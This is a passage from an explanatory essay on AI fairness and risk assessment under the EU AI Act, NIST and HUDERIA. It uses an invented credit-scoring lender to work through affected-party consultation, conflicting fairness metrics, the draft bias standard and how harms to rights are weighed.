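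Records of past harms may not fill this gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, classifies each incident by the person, group, organisation or part of nature that suffered the most direct harm. This keeps the classification consistent, but if a refused application also hurts the applicant's child, the incident would count only under the applicant. If someone never applied, there would probably be no incident report.

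Affected groups can also overlap. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) examines Article 27 with attention to intersectionality, the way several disadvantages can combine in one person. A lender might list women and migrants as separate groups and find no problem with either, while its system regularly refuses migrant women because many of them have done cleaning work without payslips.

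### How could a lender reach the people it has missed?

Developers may identify affected people without involving them. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) reports that around 30% of survey respondents expected their AI system to affect people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved such people in development. Involvement can mean consultation, which asks people for their views, or participation, which gives them a share in the decision. The all-affected principle requires participation, whereas the lender could satisfy Article 27 without consulting affected people.

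The easiest remedy is probably to ask a proxy, someone who knows the affected people's situation without being one of them. The Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Stakeholder Engagement* (2020) covers proxies and representatives as well as the people whose rights are at stake. A debt adviser who has seen 200 refused applicants could tell the lender in an afternoon what usually happens to them next. But she knows only the applicants who sought advice, and they may include few of those who found another loan within a week.

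Representative organisations can have a mandate as well as knowledge. If a tenants' union has discussed credit scoring with its members and voted on a position, it has a better claim to speak for them than an adviser does. Other organisations claim to represent a group without such a mandate. A consumer association whose members are mostly older homeowners may know little about what a 23-year-old with no credit history needs. The lender can ask how many people an organisation has heard from and whether they disagreed with each other, though a lender could also use these questions to dismiss its critics.

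An open call lets people identify themselves, so the lender depends less on knowing whom to invite. Guarantors could respond even if nobody at the lender had thought of them. But open calls favour people with free time, strong opinions and a good internet connection, and someone who avoids the lender is unlikely to read its website. To reach such people, the lender would do better to survey a random sample of residents, not just its customers, and ask whether they wanted a loan in the past year and, if they didn't apply, why not.

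All this costs money, and small lenders will find it hardest to afford. Article 27 offers some relief by letting deployers rely on earlier assessments in similar cases. Forty lenders using the same scoring system could split the cost of one good consultation, then each add what is particular to its own customers. But if the shared list of affected parties is wrong, all forty could copy the error. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, argued that consulting such institutions on the AI Office's template could make the process more cost-effective, because they would contribute their expertise early. ENNHRI has an interest in that conclusion, but adding a missing group before launch plausibly costs less than adding it after a lawsuit.

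*Proposing PaFRIA* (Ullstein, Hohendanner and colleagues, 2026) presents a participatory process designed to fit Article 27 and revised with deployers, affected end-users and experts. It identifies six clusters of tensions and turns them into principles for designing such assessments. A consultation can help decide in advance how much time and influence a loan applicant will get, though it will not remove every conflict between the lender's deadline and the applicant's wish to be heard.

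Confidentiality is a better reason for withholding some details than for avoiding consultation. The lender may fear that applicants will game the system if they learn which variables it uses, or that rivals will copy it. But the lender can ask a guarantor how a default affected her savings without revealing any variables. Few applicants would want their neighbours to know that the lender refused them, so it would have to approach them privately. ECNL accepts that a public summary may need redactions, but it treats broad claims of confidentiality with no real summary as a sign of a weak assessment.

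Outside review would help when the lender has left out a group because hearing from it would be inconvenient. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by a coalition of Spanish civil society groups, calls for deliberation with affected groups and experts, and warns that a simplified process could encourage "tick box culture". A reviewer could check the lender's list of affected groups against complaints, court cases and a map of where its customers live. The market surveillance authority will already have the assessment, but it would need enough staff to read it closely and would have to look at districts where almost nobody applies.

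## What do the frameworks mean by fairness?

A lender that has identified everyone its system affects still has to decide what it means to treat them fairly. NIST, which the US government has told to remove references to equity, says fairness is hard to define because perceptions of it differ among cultures and may change with how a system is used. Some borrowers think charging any interest is wrong, so no cutoff for approval would make the loan fair to them. Many people who accept that young drivers pay more for car insurance would object if a hospital ranked its patients using similar statistics.

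NIST names three kinds of bias to manage, none of which requires prejudice or an intention to discriminate:

- **Systemic bias** comes from the practices of organisations and of society, and can get into the data. If the lender only ever had branches in richer districts, its records contain few loans from anywhere else.
- **Computational and statistical bias** often comes from unrepresentative samples. A model trained mostly on salaried employees may misjudge freelancers.
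- **Human-cognitive bias** concerns how people interpret a system's output or fill in missing information. A loan officer might see a score of 590 and stop reading the file.

According to NIST, a system whose harmful biases have been reduced is "not necessarily fair". Even if its predictions are balanced across groups, people with disabilities may be unable to use it, for instance because a lender's application form does not work with a screen reader. The system could also make existing disparities worse.

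Under Measure 2.11 of NIST's framework, organisations evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, but the measure doesn't specify a fairness metric, which is a statistic that compares how a system treats different groups. In its Playbook, NIST suggests several, along with custom metrics developed with affected communities. The organisation also decides how large a difference between groups is acceptable, in line with its own policies and business requirements as well as law and ethics. NIST also suggests recording the metrics an organisation considered but did not use, which might reveal that it chose the one that made its system look fairest.

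### Why a lender cannot satisfy every metric

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows why the lender usually can't avoid the choice by meeting all the common metrics at once. In the lending case, the model flags applicants it expects to default, and the lender refuses them. Chouldechova's argument uses four quantities.

- **Base rate (p):** the share of a group who would default.
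- **Precision (PPV, for positive predictive value):** the share of flagged applicants who would default.
- **Miss rate (FNR, for false negative rate):** the share of would-be defaulters the model fails to flag.
- **False alarm rate (FPR, for false positive rate):** the share of good payers the model flags.

These are related, as one can see by counting the people in a group of N applicants:

1. In the group, p × N people would default. The model catches p × N × (1 − FNR) of them.
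2. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. At 80% precision, that is one wrong flag for every four correct ones.
3. The model therefore flags p × N × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV good payers.
4. The group contains (1 − p) × N good payers. Dividing the number in step 3 by this total gives the false alarm rate:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false alarm rates have to differ, unless the model makes no false alarms or catches nobody. Here is an invented example with 1,000 applicants in each group:

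| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged and refused | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, would default | 400 | 160 |
| Of these, would have repaid | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| False alarm rate | 20% (100 of 500) | 5% (40 of 800) |

The formula gives the same two false alarm rates: 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. A good payer in group A is four times as likely to be turned away as one in group B, even though refused applicants in both groups are equally likely to default.

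The lender could try to equalise the false alarm rates. If it brings group A's rate down to 5% and keeps precision at 80%, it can flag only 125 people there and will lend to 400 who default. It could instead raise group B's rate to 20% by refusing another 120 good payers there while catching the same 160 defaulters, but this would help nobody in group A.

A better model for group A would be much more attractive. Suppose it caught the same 400 defaulters with only 25 false alarms. Both groups would then have a false alarm rate of 5%, but precision would be 94% in group A and 80% in group B. Refused applicants in group B could complain that their refusals were more likely to be mistakes. Most people would presumably still prefer this outcome to the original one, because 75 more good payers get loans and nobody in group B is worse off.

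Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that about 30% of the people given a 30% risk score in each group should default. The second is that defaulters have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who repay have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold together only if both groups default at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

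A system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to one of those two special cases, so settling for approximate fairness does not avoid the problem. The proof applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement, so replacing the software with loan officers does not avoid it either.

### COMPAS and the origin of base rates

Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, answered that its high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups.

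Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended. If COMPAS had equal precision and equal miss rates for both groups, this difference alone would make the false alarm rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual gap was larger, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of black reoffenders. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cutoff for "high risk" too low, but Chouldechova also found a large gap at the higher cutoff they preferred.

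The formula takes the base rates as given, but they may be inaccurate or reflect unfair treatment. Kleinberg and colleagues describe reoffending as a future arrest, so heavier policing of one group could raise its measured rate. A lender can also influence its own base rates. If it charged group A higher interest for years, some of the defaults in its records happened because the loans were expensive. The model would then use those defaults as evidence about new applicants.

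### Which moral view favours which metric?

The metrics that conflict in the example correspond to different ideas about what people owe each other. The table applies the main metrics to the same 2,000 applicants.

| Metric | Group A | Group B | Idea behind it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | A refusal should mean the same thing for everyone |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 5% | People who would repay should have the same chance of a loan |
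| Share of applicants refused | 50% | 20% | Groups should share in loans equally |
| Share of decisions that are wrong | 20% | 8% | The system should work equally well for everyone |
| Wrongful refusals per approved defaulter | 1 | 1 | The lender should weigh the two errors in the same way for everyone |

Equal precision appeals to people who think of fairness as a matter of evidence. If refusals were less reliable in one group, a loan officer would have reason to trust them less there, and so to treat people with the same result differently because of their group.

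Someone who starts from the applicants' point of view cares more about the false alarm rate, because two people who would both repay have done nothing to deserve different chances of getting a loan. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects, regardless of morally arbitrary traits such as ethnicity. This general principle helps to explain the disagreement. If what justifies a loan is that the applicant would repay it, the principle seems to favour equal false alarm rates. If it is the lender's reasonable estimate of the risk, the principle fits better with comparing people who have the same score. The lender therefore has to decide what entitles someone to a loan before it can choose a metric.

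Equal refusal rates, usually called demographic parity, appeal to someone who thinks lenders should not pass on the effects of past injustice. But the metric ignores differences in default rates, so even a lender that refused exactly the people who would default would violate it here. If the lender refused 350 people in each group, it would have to approve at least 150 defaulters in group A and refuse at least 150 good payers in group B.

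The last two rows are based on views that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* groups under equal care. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. If group A is disadvantaged, they would ask whether the lender could reduce the group's 20% error rate, perhaps by collecting records of rent payments. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King compare the ratio between the two kinds of error across groups, and treat a difference as prima facie evidence that someone cares less about one group. In the example, the ratio is one to one for both groups, so there is no such evidence.

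The right metric also depends on what the lender does with a flag. If it offered flagged applicants free debt advice instead of refusing them, good payers in group A would have little reason to complain about extra false alarms. An error can also do more harm in one group than in another. A refusal may do more harm to someone with no savings, for example, and Robert Long argues that fairness can then require different cutoffs for different groups, though many people would regard different cutoffs as the clearest case of unfairness.

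The names of the metrics can also mislead. "Equal opportunity" usually means that a system correctly identifies the same share of positive cases in each group. This protects good payers if the software company counts repayment as the positive outcome. Here the company counts default as positive, so the formula compares the share of defaulters the system misses in each group and doesn't protect good payers. A board that approves "equal opportunity" should ask which outcome counts as positive.

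### Hedden's argument against most of the metrics

The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks people have been too pessimistic about the mathematical conflicts between fairness metrics. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he considers eleven metrics and argues that none of them is a requirement of fairness, except perhaps calibration within groups. If most of the metrics are not required, conflicts between them do not make fairness impossible.

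Hedden's argument uses an example in which each person receives a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Hedden considers the algorithm perfectly fair.

Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has ten people with coins labelled 0.6 and ten with 0.4. If the coins land as often as their labels predict, each room has ten heads, so the base rates are equal. The results still differ:

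| | Room A | Room B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 75% (9 of 12) | 60% (6 of 10) |
| Miss rate | 10% (1 of 10) | 40% (4 of 10) |
| False alarm rate | 30% (3 of 10) | 40% (4 of 10) |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |

This happens because room A has clearer cases. A coin that lands heads 75% of the time is easier to predict than one that does so 60% of the time. Something similar could happen in lending if one group contained mostly people with very good or very bad records and another mostly borderline cases. Calibration is the only criterion met in the coin example, because the labels mean the same in both rooms. Precision differs between the rooms, so on Hedden's view neither Northpointe's main defence of COMPAS nor ProPublica's criticism of it was based on a measure that fairness requires to be equal.

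Calibration alone is a weak safeguard. The lender in the earlier example could give everyone in group A a 50% risk of default and everyone in group B a 20% risk, and both scores would be perfectly calibrated. With a cutoff of 30%, the lender would refuse all of group A, including the 500 who would repay. Hedden can reject this system because he does not think calibration is sufficient for fairness, and he suggests that fairness may also require ignoring group membership. But he notes that the two requirements can conflict. If the coins had no labels, and we knew only that room A's coins land heads 10% of the time and room B's 30%, calibrated predictions would have to depend on the room.

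Several replies focus on the difference between coins and people. Viganò, Heitz and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, point out that each person's label describes their own coin, whereas most predictions about people come from data on other, similar people. They think this difference is morally important, so fairness may require a metric for loans even if it doesn't for coins. Loan applicants often resent paying for other people's defaults. Hedden might answer that he needs only one case of a fair system that violates the metric. But that answer works only if fairness requires the same of both kinds of prediction, which Viganò and colleagues deny.

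David Grant objects that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes. A reliable payer in a poor neighbourhood may be unable to show the lender that she differs from her neighbours. This problem doesn't arise in Hedden's rooms, because every coin is correctly labelled.

Lily Hu questions calibration itself. Unless a score is perfectly accurate, it cannot be calibrated for every group people belong to, even if it is calibrated for men and women or for two ethnic groups. A 30% risk score might mean the same thing for women as for men, but something different for self-employed women over fifty. In her view, the score's meaning depends on the person's group, so the lender again has to choose which groups matter.

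Fabian Beigang proposes comparing matched pairs, people who are alike in everything except the trait being examined, and checking whether precision and error rates are equal among them. This could remove the conflict caused by different base rates. But the lender would have to decide what counts as alike. If discrimination has lowered one group's incomes and the lender matches applicants by income, the comparison will miss some of the unfairness it should detect.

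Hedden's argument seems to work against anyone who treats an unequal false alarm rate as proof of unfairness. It matters less for risk management, which mostly needs warning signs. He accepts that a violation can be evidence of unfairness, and Deborah Hellman similarly treats unequal error ratios as suggestive. A lender that finds false alarm rates of 20% and 5% for two groups has good reason to investigate. Changing the model may not be the right response, since the unfairness could lie in how the lender uses the predictions or in the conditions under which people borrow.

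### Non-discrimination law and the AI Act's data rules

European law addresses fairness through rules against discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. If groups A and B were ethnic groups, the lender's single cutoff could be indirect discrimination. The lender would then have to show that it pursued a legitimate aim, presumably avoiding bad loans, and that it had no less harmful way to do so. The second point would be hard to show if the lender could have bought the better model for group A at a reasonable price.

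This test does not require a court to pick one metric for all cases, but it gives the lender little certainty in advance. Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for the national bodies that enforce equality law, lists ambiguous thresholds and the use of statistical evidence in court among the open challenges. It also lists discrimination against new groups that the law does not protect. For example, a model could learn to refuse people with prepaid phones.

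A company can be found to have discriminated even if it did not intend to. In 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and France's equality regulator both found that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements was discriminatory. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, recounts that the campaign group Global Witness had placed job advertisements in France without targeting either sex. Women made up 93% of those who saw the preschool teacher advertisements and 6% of those who saw the mechanic advertisements. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French decision and said its algorithms aim to reach the people most interested.

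Before a high-risk system goes on sale, Article 10 of the AI Act requires its provider to examine the data for biases that are likely to lead to prohibited discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and to take measures against them. The article does not specify a fairness metric. A harmonised standard is supposed to supply the detail, although *Standardised bias?* identifies feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights as limits on what standards bodies can do here.

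### The draft bias standard

That standard is prEN 18283, which CEN and CENELEC are still drafting. They had a working draft in March 2026 and opened the standard for public comment in October. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the German edition of the draft under November. The standard is well behind the one on quality management, which on 14 October became the first AI Act standard to be cited in the Official Journal. Until the Commission cites the bias standard there too, a provider that follows it gets no presumption of conformity.

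The scope in DIN's abstract includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Smith (2023) explains in *Operationalising AI bias standards* that ISO and IEC define bias neutrally, as a systematic difference in treatment. A credit model treats likely defaulters differently on purpose, so drafters need another word, here "unwanted", for the differences that are a problem.

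It is unclear who decides whether a bias is unwanted. In February, ETUC's newsletter described the draft as addressing bias "not intended" by the provider or deployer. Suppose the software company specifies equal precision, knowing that good payers in group A will face more refusals. It could argue that the gap is not unwanted because the company accepted it, even though a refused applicant did not want it. The word "including" in DIN's abstract may allow the draft to cover such cases, and discrimination law applies to them either way.

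The draft openly acknowledges that providers cannot optimise all the metrics at once. According to Napolitano, a provider has to:

1. identify the groups at risk, starting from the traits listed in Article 21 of the EU Charter, which include sex, ethnic origin, disability and age
2. choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice
3. set its error tolerances before testing
4. record all this in a "bias profile" within the system's technical documentation

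The provider must test the data and the system's output, but testing real-world outcomes is only recommended. The provider also has the burden of showing that the system is acceptable.

This is considerably more than NIST asks for. But two companies could sell identical software with the results in the lending example and reach opposite conclusions. With a tolerance of two percentage points, a company that chooses equal precision passes, while one that chooses equal false alarm rates fails by 13 points. An assessor could reject a poorly justified choice, though for most high-risk systems the assessor is the company itself.

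The applicants will probably not know which metric the company chose, because the bias profile goes to the authorities, not the public. Napolitano notes that discrimination is then usually discovered only when someone looks for it, as Global Witness did. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice considered a German company's automated credit scores because one person who had been denied credit challenged the decision.

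Someone who suspects a pattern of bias also needs data on groups to measure it, and Equinet lists gaps in this data as a further challenge. If a lender never asks about ethnicity, neither the lender nor a refused applicant's lawyer can directly calculate its false alarm rate for any ethnic group.

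## What counts as harm?

A lender that can measure its false alarm rate still has to decide what kind of harm a false alarm is. The main frameworks list different harms, so the same mistaken loan refusal can look serious under one and trivial under another.

### Whose losses are on the list

The list in NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the first chapter of its framework, has three headings:

- **Harm to people** includes damage to someone's civil liberties, rights or safety, discrimination against a group, and harm to society.
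- **Harm to an organisation** includes damage to its operations or reputation, security breaches and lost money.
- **Harm to an ecosystem** includes damage to the financial system, supply chains or the natural environment.

NIST therefore counts both a lender's bad press and a violation of an applicant's civil liberties as harms, and it does not rank them. This makes some sense, because few companies would adopt a framework that ignored their own losses. But a lender with a limited budget could spend most of it protecting its reputation and still be managing AI risk as NIST defines it.

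The AI Act's risk rules concern harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, not the lender's own losses. The draft standard for Article 9 concerns the same harms. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* notes that health includes psychological health, and that the Act also aims to protect democracy, the rule of law and the environment. The three categories are broader than they first look, since the rights in the EU Charter range from human dignity to good administration.

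Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation assesses the risks to its own objectives. According to Dhiman, it must also assess a system's impact on individuals, groups and society where that impact could be high. A lender might therefore have two documents about the same scoring system, one on the risks to its own objectives and one on the system's impact on others.

### Three records of one refusal

Suppose a self-employed migrant asks for €3,000 to pay the deposit on a flat. She would have repaid it, but the system misreads her irregular income and the lender refuses. She loses the flat. Three people at the lender might record this differently:

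| Record | What happened | Who was harmed | Size of the harm | What would fix it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data scientist's error log | A false alarm | Nobody in particular | One of 400 in 10,000 applications | Better income data |
| Lawyer's risk register | A possible discrimination claim | The lender | A 2% chance of a €30,000 claim, or €600 | A settlement, or better paperwork |
| Rights assessment | Possible unequal treatment, with no real way to challenge it | The applicant | A lost home, which money may not restore | A new decision, and compensation |

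The second and third records can move in opposite directions. If the lender stopped giving reasons for refusals, fewer people would realise that they had a claim. If the chance of a claim fell from 2% to 0.5%, the legal risk would fall from €600 to €150 per wrongful refusal, but the applicant would be less likely to get the decision corrected. Until a regulator noticed, a lender that managed only its own legal risk could count this as an improvement.

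In *Real World Cases of Annex III AI Act applications that posed risks*, MacLaren, Ceross and colleagues (2024) define harm as interference with a fundamental right. They report that the American lender Upstart offered black and Hispanic applicants loans on seriously unequal terms, which they see as a clear risk to the right to non-discrimination. They add that opaque insurance pricing also threatens the right to an effective remedy, because customers can hardly challenge discrimination they cannot see.

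The rights record also misses some harms, because nobody has a general right to a loan. If the system had misread the applicant's income because of a random typing error, and the lender had handled her complaint properly, she would still have lost the flat, but it would be hard to name a right that the lender had violated. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Potential Harms of Automated Decision-making* (2025) has a separate category for harms that are usually legal but strike people as unfair. Many wrongful refusals probably belong there, and a lender that replaced its error log with a rights assessment would miss them.

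### How HUDERIA works

The most detailed public method for the third kind of record comes from the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out a way to assess an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is not binding, and public bodies and companies can use all of it or only parts. It has four elements:

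1. **Context-based risk analysis.** A team describes the system's purpose, data and affected people. It then looks for risk factors, meaning conditions that make harm more likely without necessarily causing it, in the setting, the design and the planned use. The lender might note that lending has a history of discrimination, that its data contain few freelancers and that its loan officers rarely question a score. Next, the team maps possible harms against 17 areas of concern, from physical integrity to the rule of law, and gives each harm a first rating. Finally, it decides whether the system needs further assessment and whether to build or use it at all.
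2. **Stakeholder engagement.** If the team decides to run this step, it chooses whom to involve and how. It also considers how its members' own backgrounds limit what they notice. A team of salaried homeowners might not think of deposits on rented flats.
3. **Risk and impact assessment.** The team works out how each harm could come about, looks for harms it has missed and rates them all again in more detail.
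4. **Mitigation plan.** The team prefers to avoid a harm altogether, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier situation, and only then to compensate them. It also plans remedies and later reviews.

The rating of a harm's severity has three parts. *Scale* is how serious the harm is for the people who suffer it, with attention to those whom it would hit hardest. *Scope* is how many people it affects and for how long, including what share of a vulnerable group. *Reversibility* is how far, and with how much effort, those people could get back to where they were. The team sets probability beside these three. For the lender, some invented ratings might look like this:

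| Possible harm | Scale | Scope | Reversibility | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants lose a home after a wrongful refusal | High | About 20 people a year | Low | Medium |
| The system reads more of people's bank statements than it needs | Low for each person | All 10,000 applicants | Low, since the lender cannot unsee the data | Almost certain |
| The system refuses migrants more often because their records are short | High | Several hundred people over some years | Medium, if the lender reopens old cases | Unknown until the lender tests for it |

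HUDERIA has no fixed formula for combining the columns, so a team may use numbers, a matrix or written rules. The Council of Europe suggests paying attention to both grave harms that affect few people and slight harms that affect many. For democracy and the rule of law, it suggests paying attention to wide and lasting effects. Two competent teams could therefore agree on every cell above and still disagree about whether the lost homes or the bank statements come first.

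The team decides whether to use the system at all by answering the method's "zero questions". One is whether an existing process would do the job better, given the risk that AI adds. Others are whether the data are good enough, whether the effects would be equitable across groups and whether anyone could misuse the system. The team weighs the benefits against the risks, but it would reject a use that is incompatible with human rights, however large the benefits.

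All this gives the lender much better questions than "what could go wrong?", but it gives an applicant rather little to enforce. The lender chooses the team and the rating method, and can skip the engagement. When the Council of Europe published the text in April 2026, it had not yet issued the detailed guidance on whom to engage and how.

### Can a right be a risk?

The AI Act applies the usual definition of risk, likelihood combined with severity, to rights as well. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* reports that several legal scholars find this close to contradictory. Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, for instance, see fundamental rights as moral boundaries on what public and private bodies may do. A risk calculation could permit any action that such a boundary rules out, if the calculated risk were small enough or the gain large enough.

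Suppose a faster system would save 200,000 applicants five minutes each, which the lender values at €1 a person, or €200,000 in all. It would also cause the lender to refuse eight people a year because of their ethnicity, and the lender values each of these harms at €20,000, or €160,000 in all. On these figures, the benefits outweigh the harms. Yet no applicant who lost five minutes because the lender rejected the system would have a complaint remotely as serious as that of someone refused because of their ethnicity.

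The calculation went wrong when the lender added up small conveniences across many people and set the total against a few people's rights, not when it multiplied likelihood by severity to get the €160,000. A lender could use the same multiplication to decide which of two kinds of discrimination to fix first, without weighing either against anyone's convenience.

Multiplying severity by likelihood also has a more technical problem. Most assessments of rights use levels such as "medium" and "very high", which rank harms without specifying how far apart they are. Suppose the four levels of severity count as 1, 2, 3 and 4. A harm of medium severity with a likelihood of 3 scores 6, and a very severe harm with a likelihood of 1 scores 4, so the medium harm ranks higher. If the levels count as 1, 2, 4 and 8 instead, the scores are 6 and 8, and the order reverses even though both harms were assessed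 at the same levels as before.

Defenders of the risk approach reply that courts already weigh most rights. Under the proportionality test, which resembles the one for indirect discrimination, an interference with a right must serve a legitimate aim, use the least intrusive measure that works and not be out of proportion to the aim. To apply the test, a court has to judge how serious the interference is. EU judges have even put a price on one, ordering the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission had stated that it could not express the impact on fundamental rights in money.

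This reply is partly right, but proportionality is stricter than the lender's sum. If a €5,000 software change would prevent the eight discriminatory refusals, the system without that change still passes the sum but fails the court's test, because a less intrusive measure was available. Some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, cannot be weighed at all. A court also hears the person affected, gives reasons and gains nothing from the result, while the lender weighs alone, in advance and with money at stake.

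The better argument for ranking harms is that it is hard to act on them otherwise. Every way of lending carries some chance of discrimination, even when a loan officer makes the decision without software, so a rule against ever risking a violation would forbid lending. A lender with forty possible violations and two compliance staff will deal with some before others whether or not it admits to a ranking, and disclosing the ranking at least lets critics dispute it.

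One compromise is for the lender to sort harms by severity before considering likelihood, so that a tiny probability cannot reduce a grave harm to a low score. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk* reads the Act this way, since some of the Act's bans apply however unlikely the harm is in a given case. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) instead puts an estimate of likelihood and severity first and a balancing test second. Either approach seems better than a single score because it shows where the lender made the trade-off.

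Neither would stop what *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk* calls "risk hacking", in which a company picks the interpretation of risk that suits it. Suppose each application has a one-in-10,000 chance of exposing someone's bank statements. The lender can truthfully report a risk of 0.01%. But if it handles 20,000 applications a year, the annual chance of at least one exposure is about 86%. A company could also collect little data on harms, observe none and put their probability at zero.

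### Harms that fall outside the lists

Slow harms are easy to miss when each assessment covers one system or one decision. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse one good applicant in ten. If their mistakes were independent, all five would refuse only one good applicant in 100,000. If they all buy the same software and use the same data, all five could refuse the same one in ten. Each lender's error log would look the same in both cases. HUDERIA handles this better because it prompts a team to consider what happens when other organisations use similar systems, but a lender would need to know what its rivals had bought to work that out.

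Collective and cultural harms are even harder to assess. In a hypothetical town, immigrant families have long lent to one another through savings clubs. The scoring system counts only formal loans, so younger people leave the clubs to build a credit record, and the clubs close. Nobody was unfairly refused a loan, and no individual member can point to a violated right. NIST's categories of group and societal harm could include this loss, but they come with no method for assessing it. HUDERIA's 17 areas include culture and language, but the only areas suggested for financial services are privacy, equality and property, so a lender that followed the suggestion would not check for cultural harm. An article in Lawfare observes that privacy and discrimination have become almost reflexive concerns for people working on AI, which has drawn some attention away from other rights. Shany (2025) raises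 the possibility of extending human rights to cover new needs and interests that AI affects, but this would help only after someone had noticed the harm.

People outside the country of use get the least protection from the AI Act, which mainly covers systems sold or used in the EU and the people they affect there. If the software company sells the same scoring system to a lender in Kenya, applicants there generally cannot rely on the Act's high-risk requirements. ASEF (2025), a background paper for a seminar of Asian and European governments, describes how uneven regulation makes such cross-border harms worse. NIST's list of harms is not limited by country and includes harm to the planet. HUDERIA covers global effects, including child labour in supply chains, but leaves each state to apply its own laws and international obligations.

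The last gap is the harm of not using a system. The AI Act's definition of risk covers only harm, although its recitals acknowledge AI's benefits. NIST deliberately chose a broader definition that includes positive consequences, and SCSP, an American think tank, lists examples of both benefits and harms for regulators to consider. HUDERIA includes benefits through its zero questions. Suppose loan officers wrongly refuse 600 of 10,000 applicants and an AI system would wrongly refuse 400. If the lender rejects the system because of those 400, its risk file will not record the 200 additional applicants whom the loan officers wrongly refuse.

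But the 400 need not all be among the 600. If only 150 people are on both lists, the system would help 450 applicants whom the officers would have refused, and refuse 250 whom the officers would have approved. A net gain of 200 is a good reason to use the system, but it does little to justify the decision to one of the 250, particularly if most of them are migrants with short records.

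## Who wrote the frameworks, and who was consulted?

A lender may never check for cultural harm because the framework it uses doesn't list it. The frameworks differed a good deal in who wrote these lists and who could object to a draft.

| Framework | Who drafted it | Who could comment | Who had the last word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST's framework | NIST staff | Anyone | NIST |
| EU expert group's guidelines | 52 experts chosen by the Commission | Anyone, for six weeks | The group, by consensus |
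| OECD principles | An expert group, then OECD officials and delegates | Mainly governments and the bodies that advise the OECD | Governments |
| UNESCO Recommendation | 24 experts, then government delegates | Anyone, online | Governments |
| European standards for the AI Act | Working groups of a standards committee | Members of national standards bodies, then the public | National standards bodies by vote, then the Commission |

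### How the EU expert group worked

The Commission chose the group's 52 members after an open call in 2018. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, reports in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the members came from 28 countries and that 44% were women. In slides for a talk at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and ten from civil society. In *No red lines*, an article on AlgorithmWatch's site, Klöver and Fanta counted trade associations with the companies, for a total of 26, half the group.

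These 26 did not all want the same things. The European Banking Federation might well side with the lender in a dispute over a refused loan, while Airbus, another member, presumably had no strong view on loans. Some interests were also represented more than once. Klöver and Fanta point out that the software company SAP had an employee in the group and belonged to DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association with its own seat, and that the group's chair sat on SAP's supervisory board. The consumer organisations BEUC and ANEC probably came closest to representing loan applicants.

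The group adopted its documents by consensus, and its rules allowed a vote only if consensus failed. Smuha concludes that no stakeholder group could impose its views on the others. That seems right, but consensus also makes it easy to keep things out of a text, because a few determined members can hold up a ban that everyone else supports. In a simple-majority vote, 26 members could have blocked any proposal but not passed one. Members could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion. None did, although the guidelines state on their first page that the members don't all agree with every statement.

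The group published a draft on 18 December 2018 and received comments from over 500 people and organisations. Smuha describes several changes that followed:

- Commenters complained that the draft mixed up ethics and law, and at worst seemed to offer ethics as a substitute for law. The group set up a small legal task force and made lawfulness a separate component of trustworthy AI.
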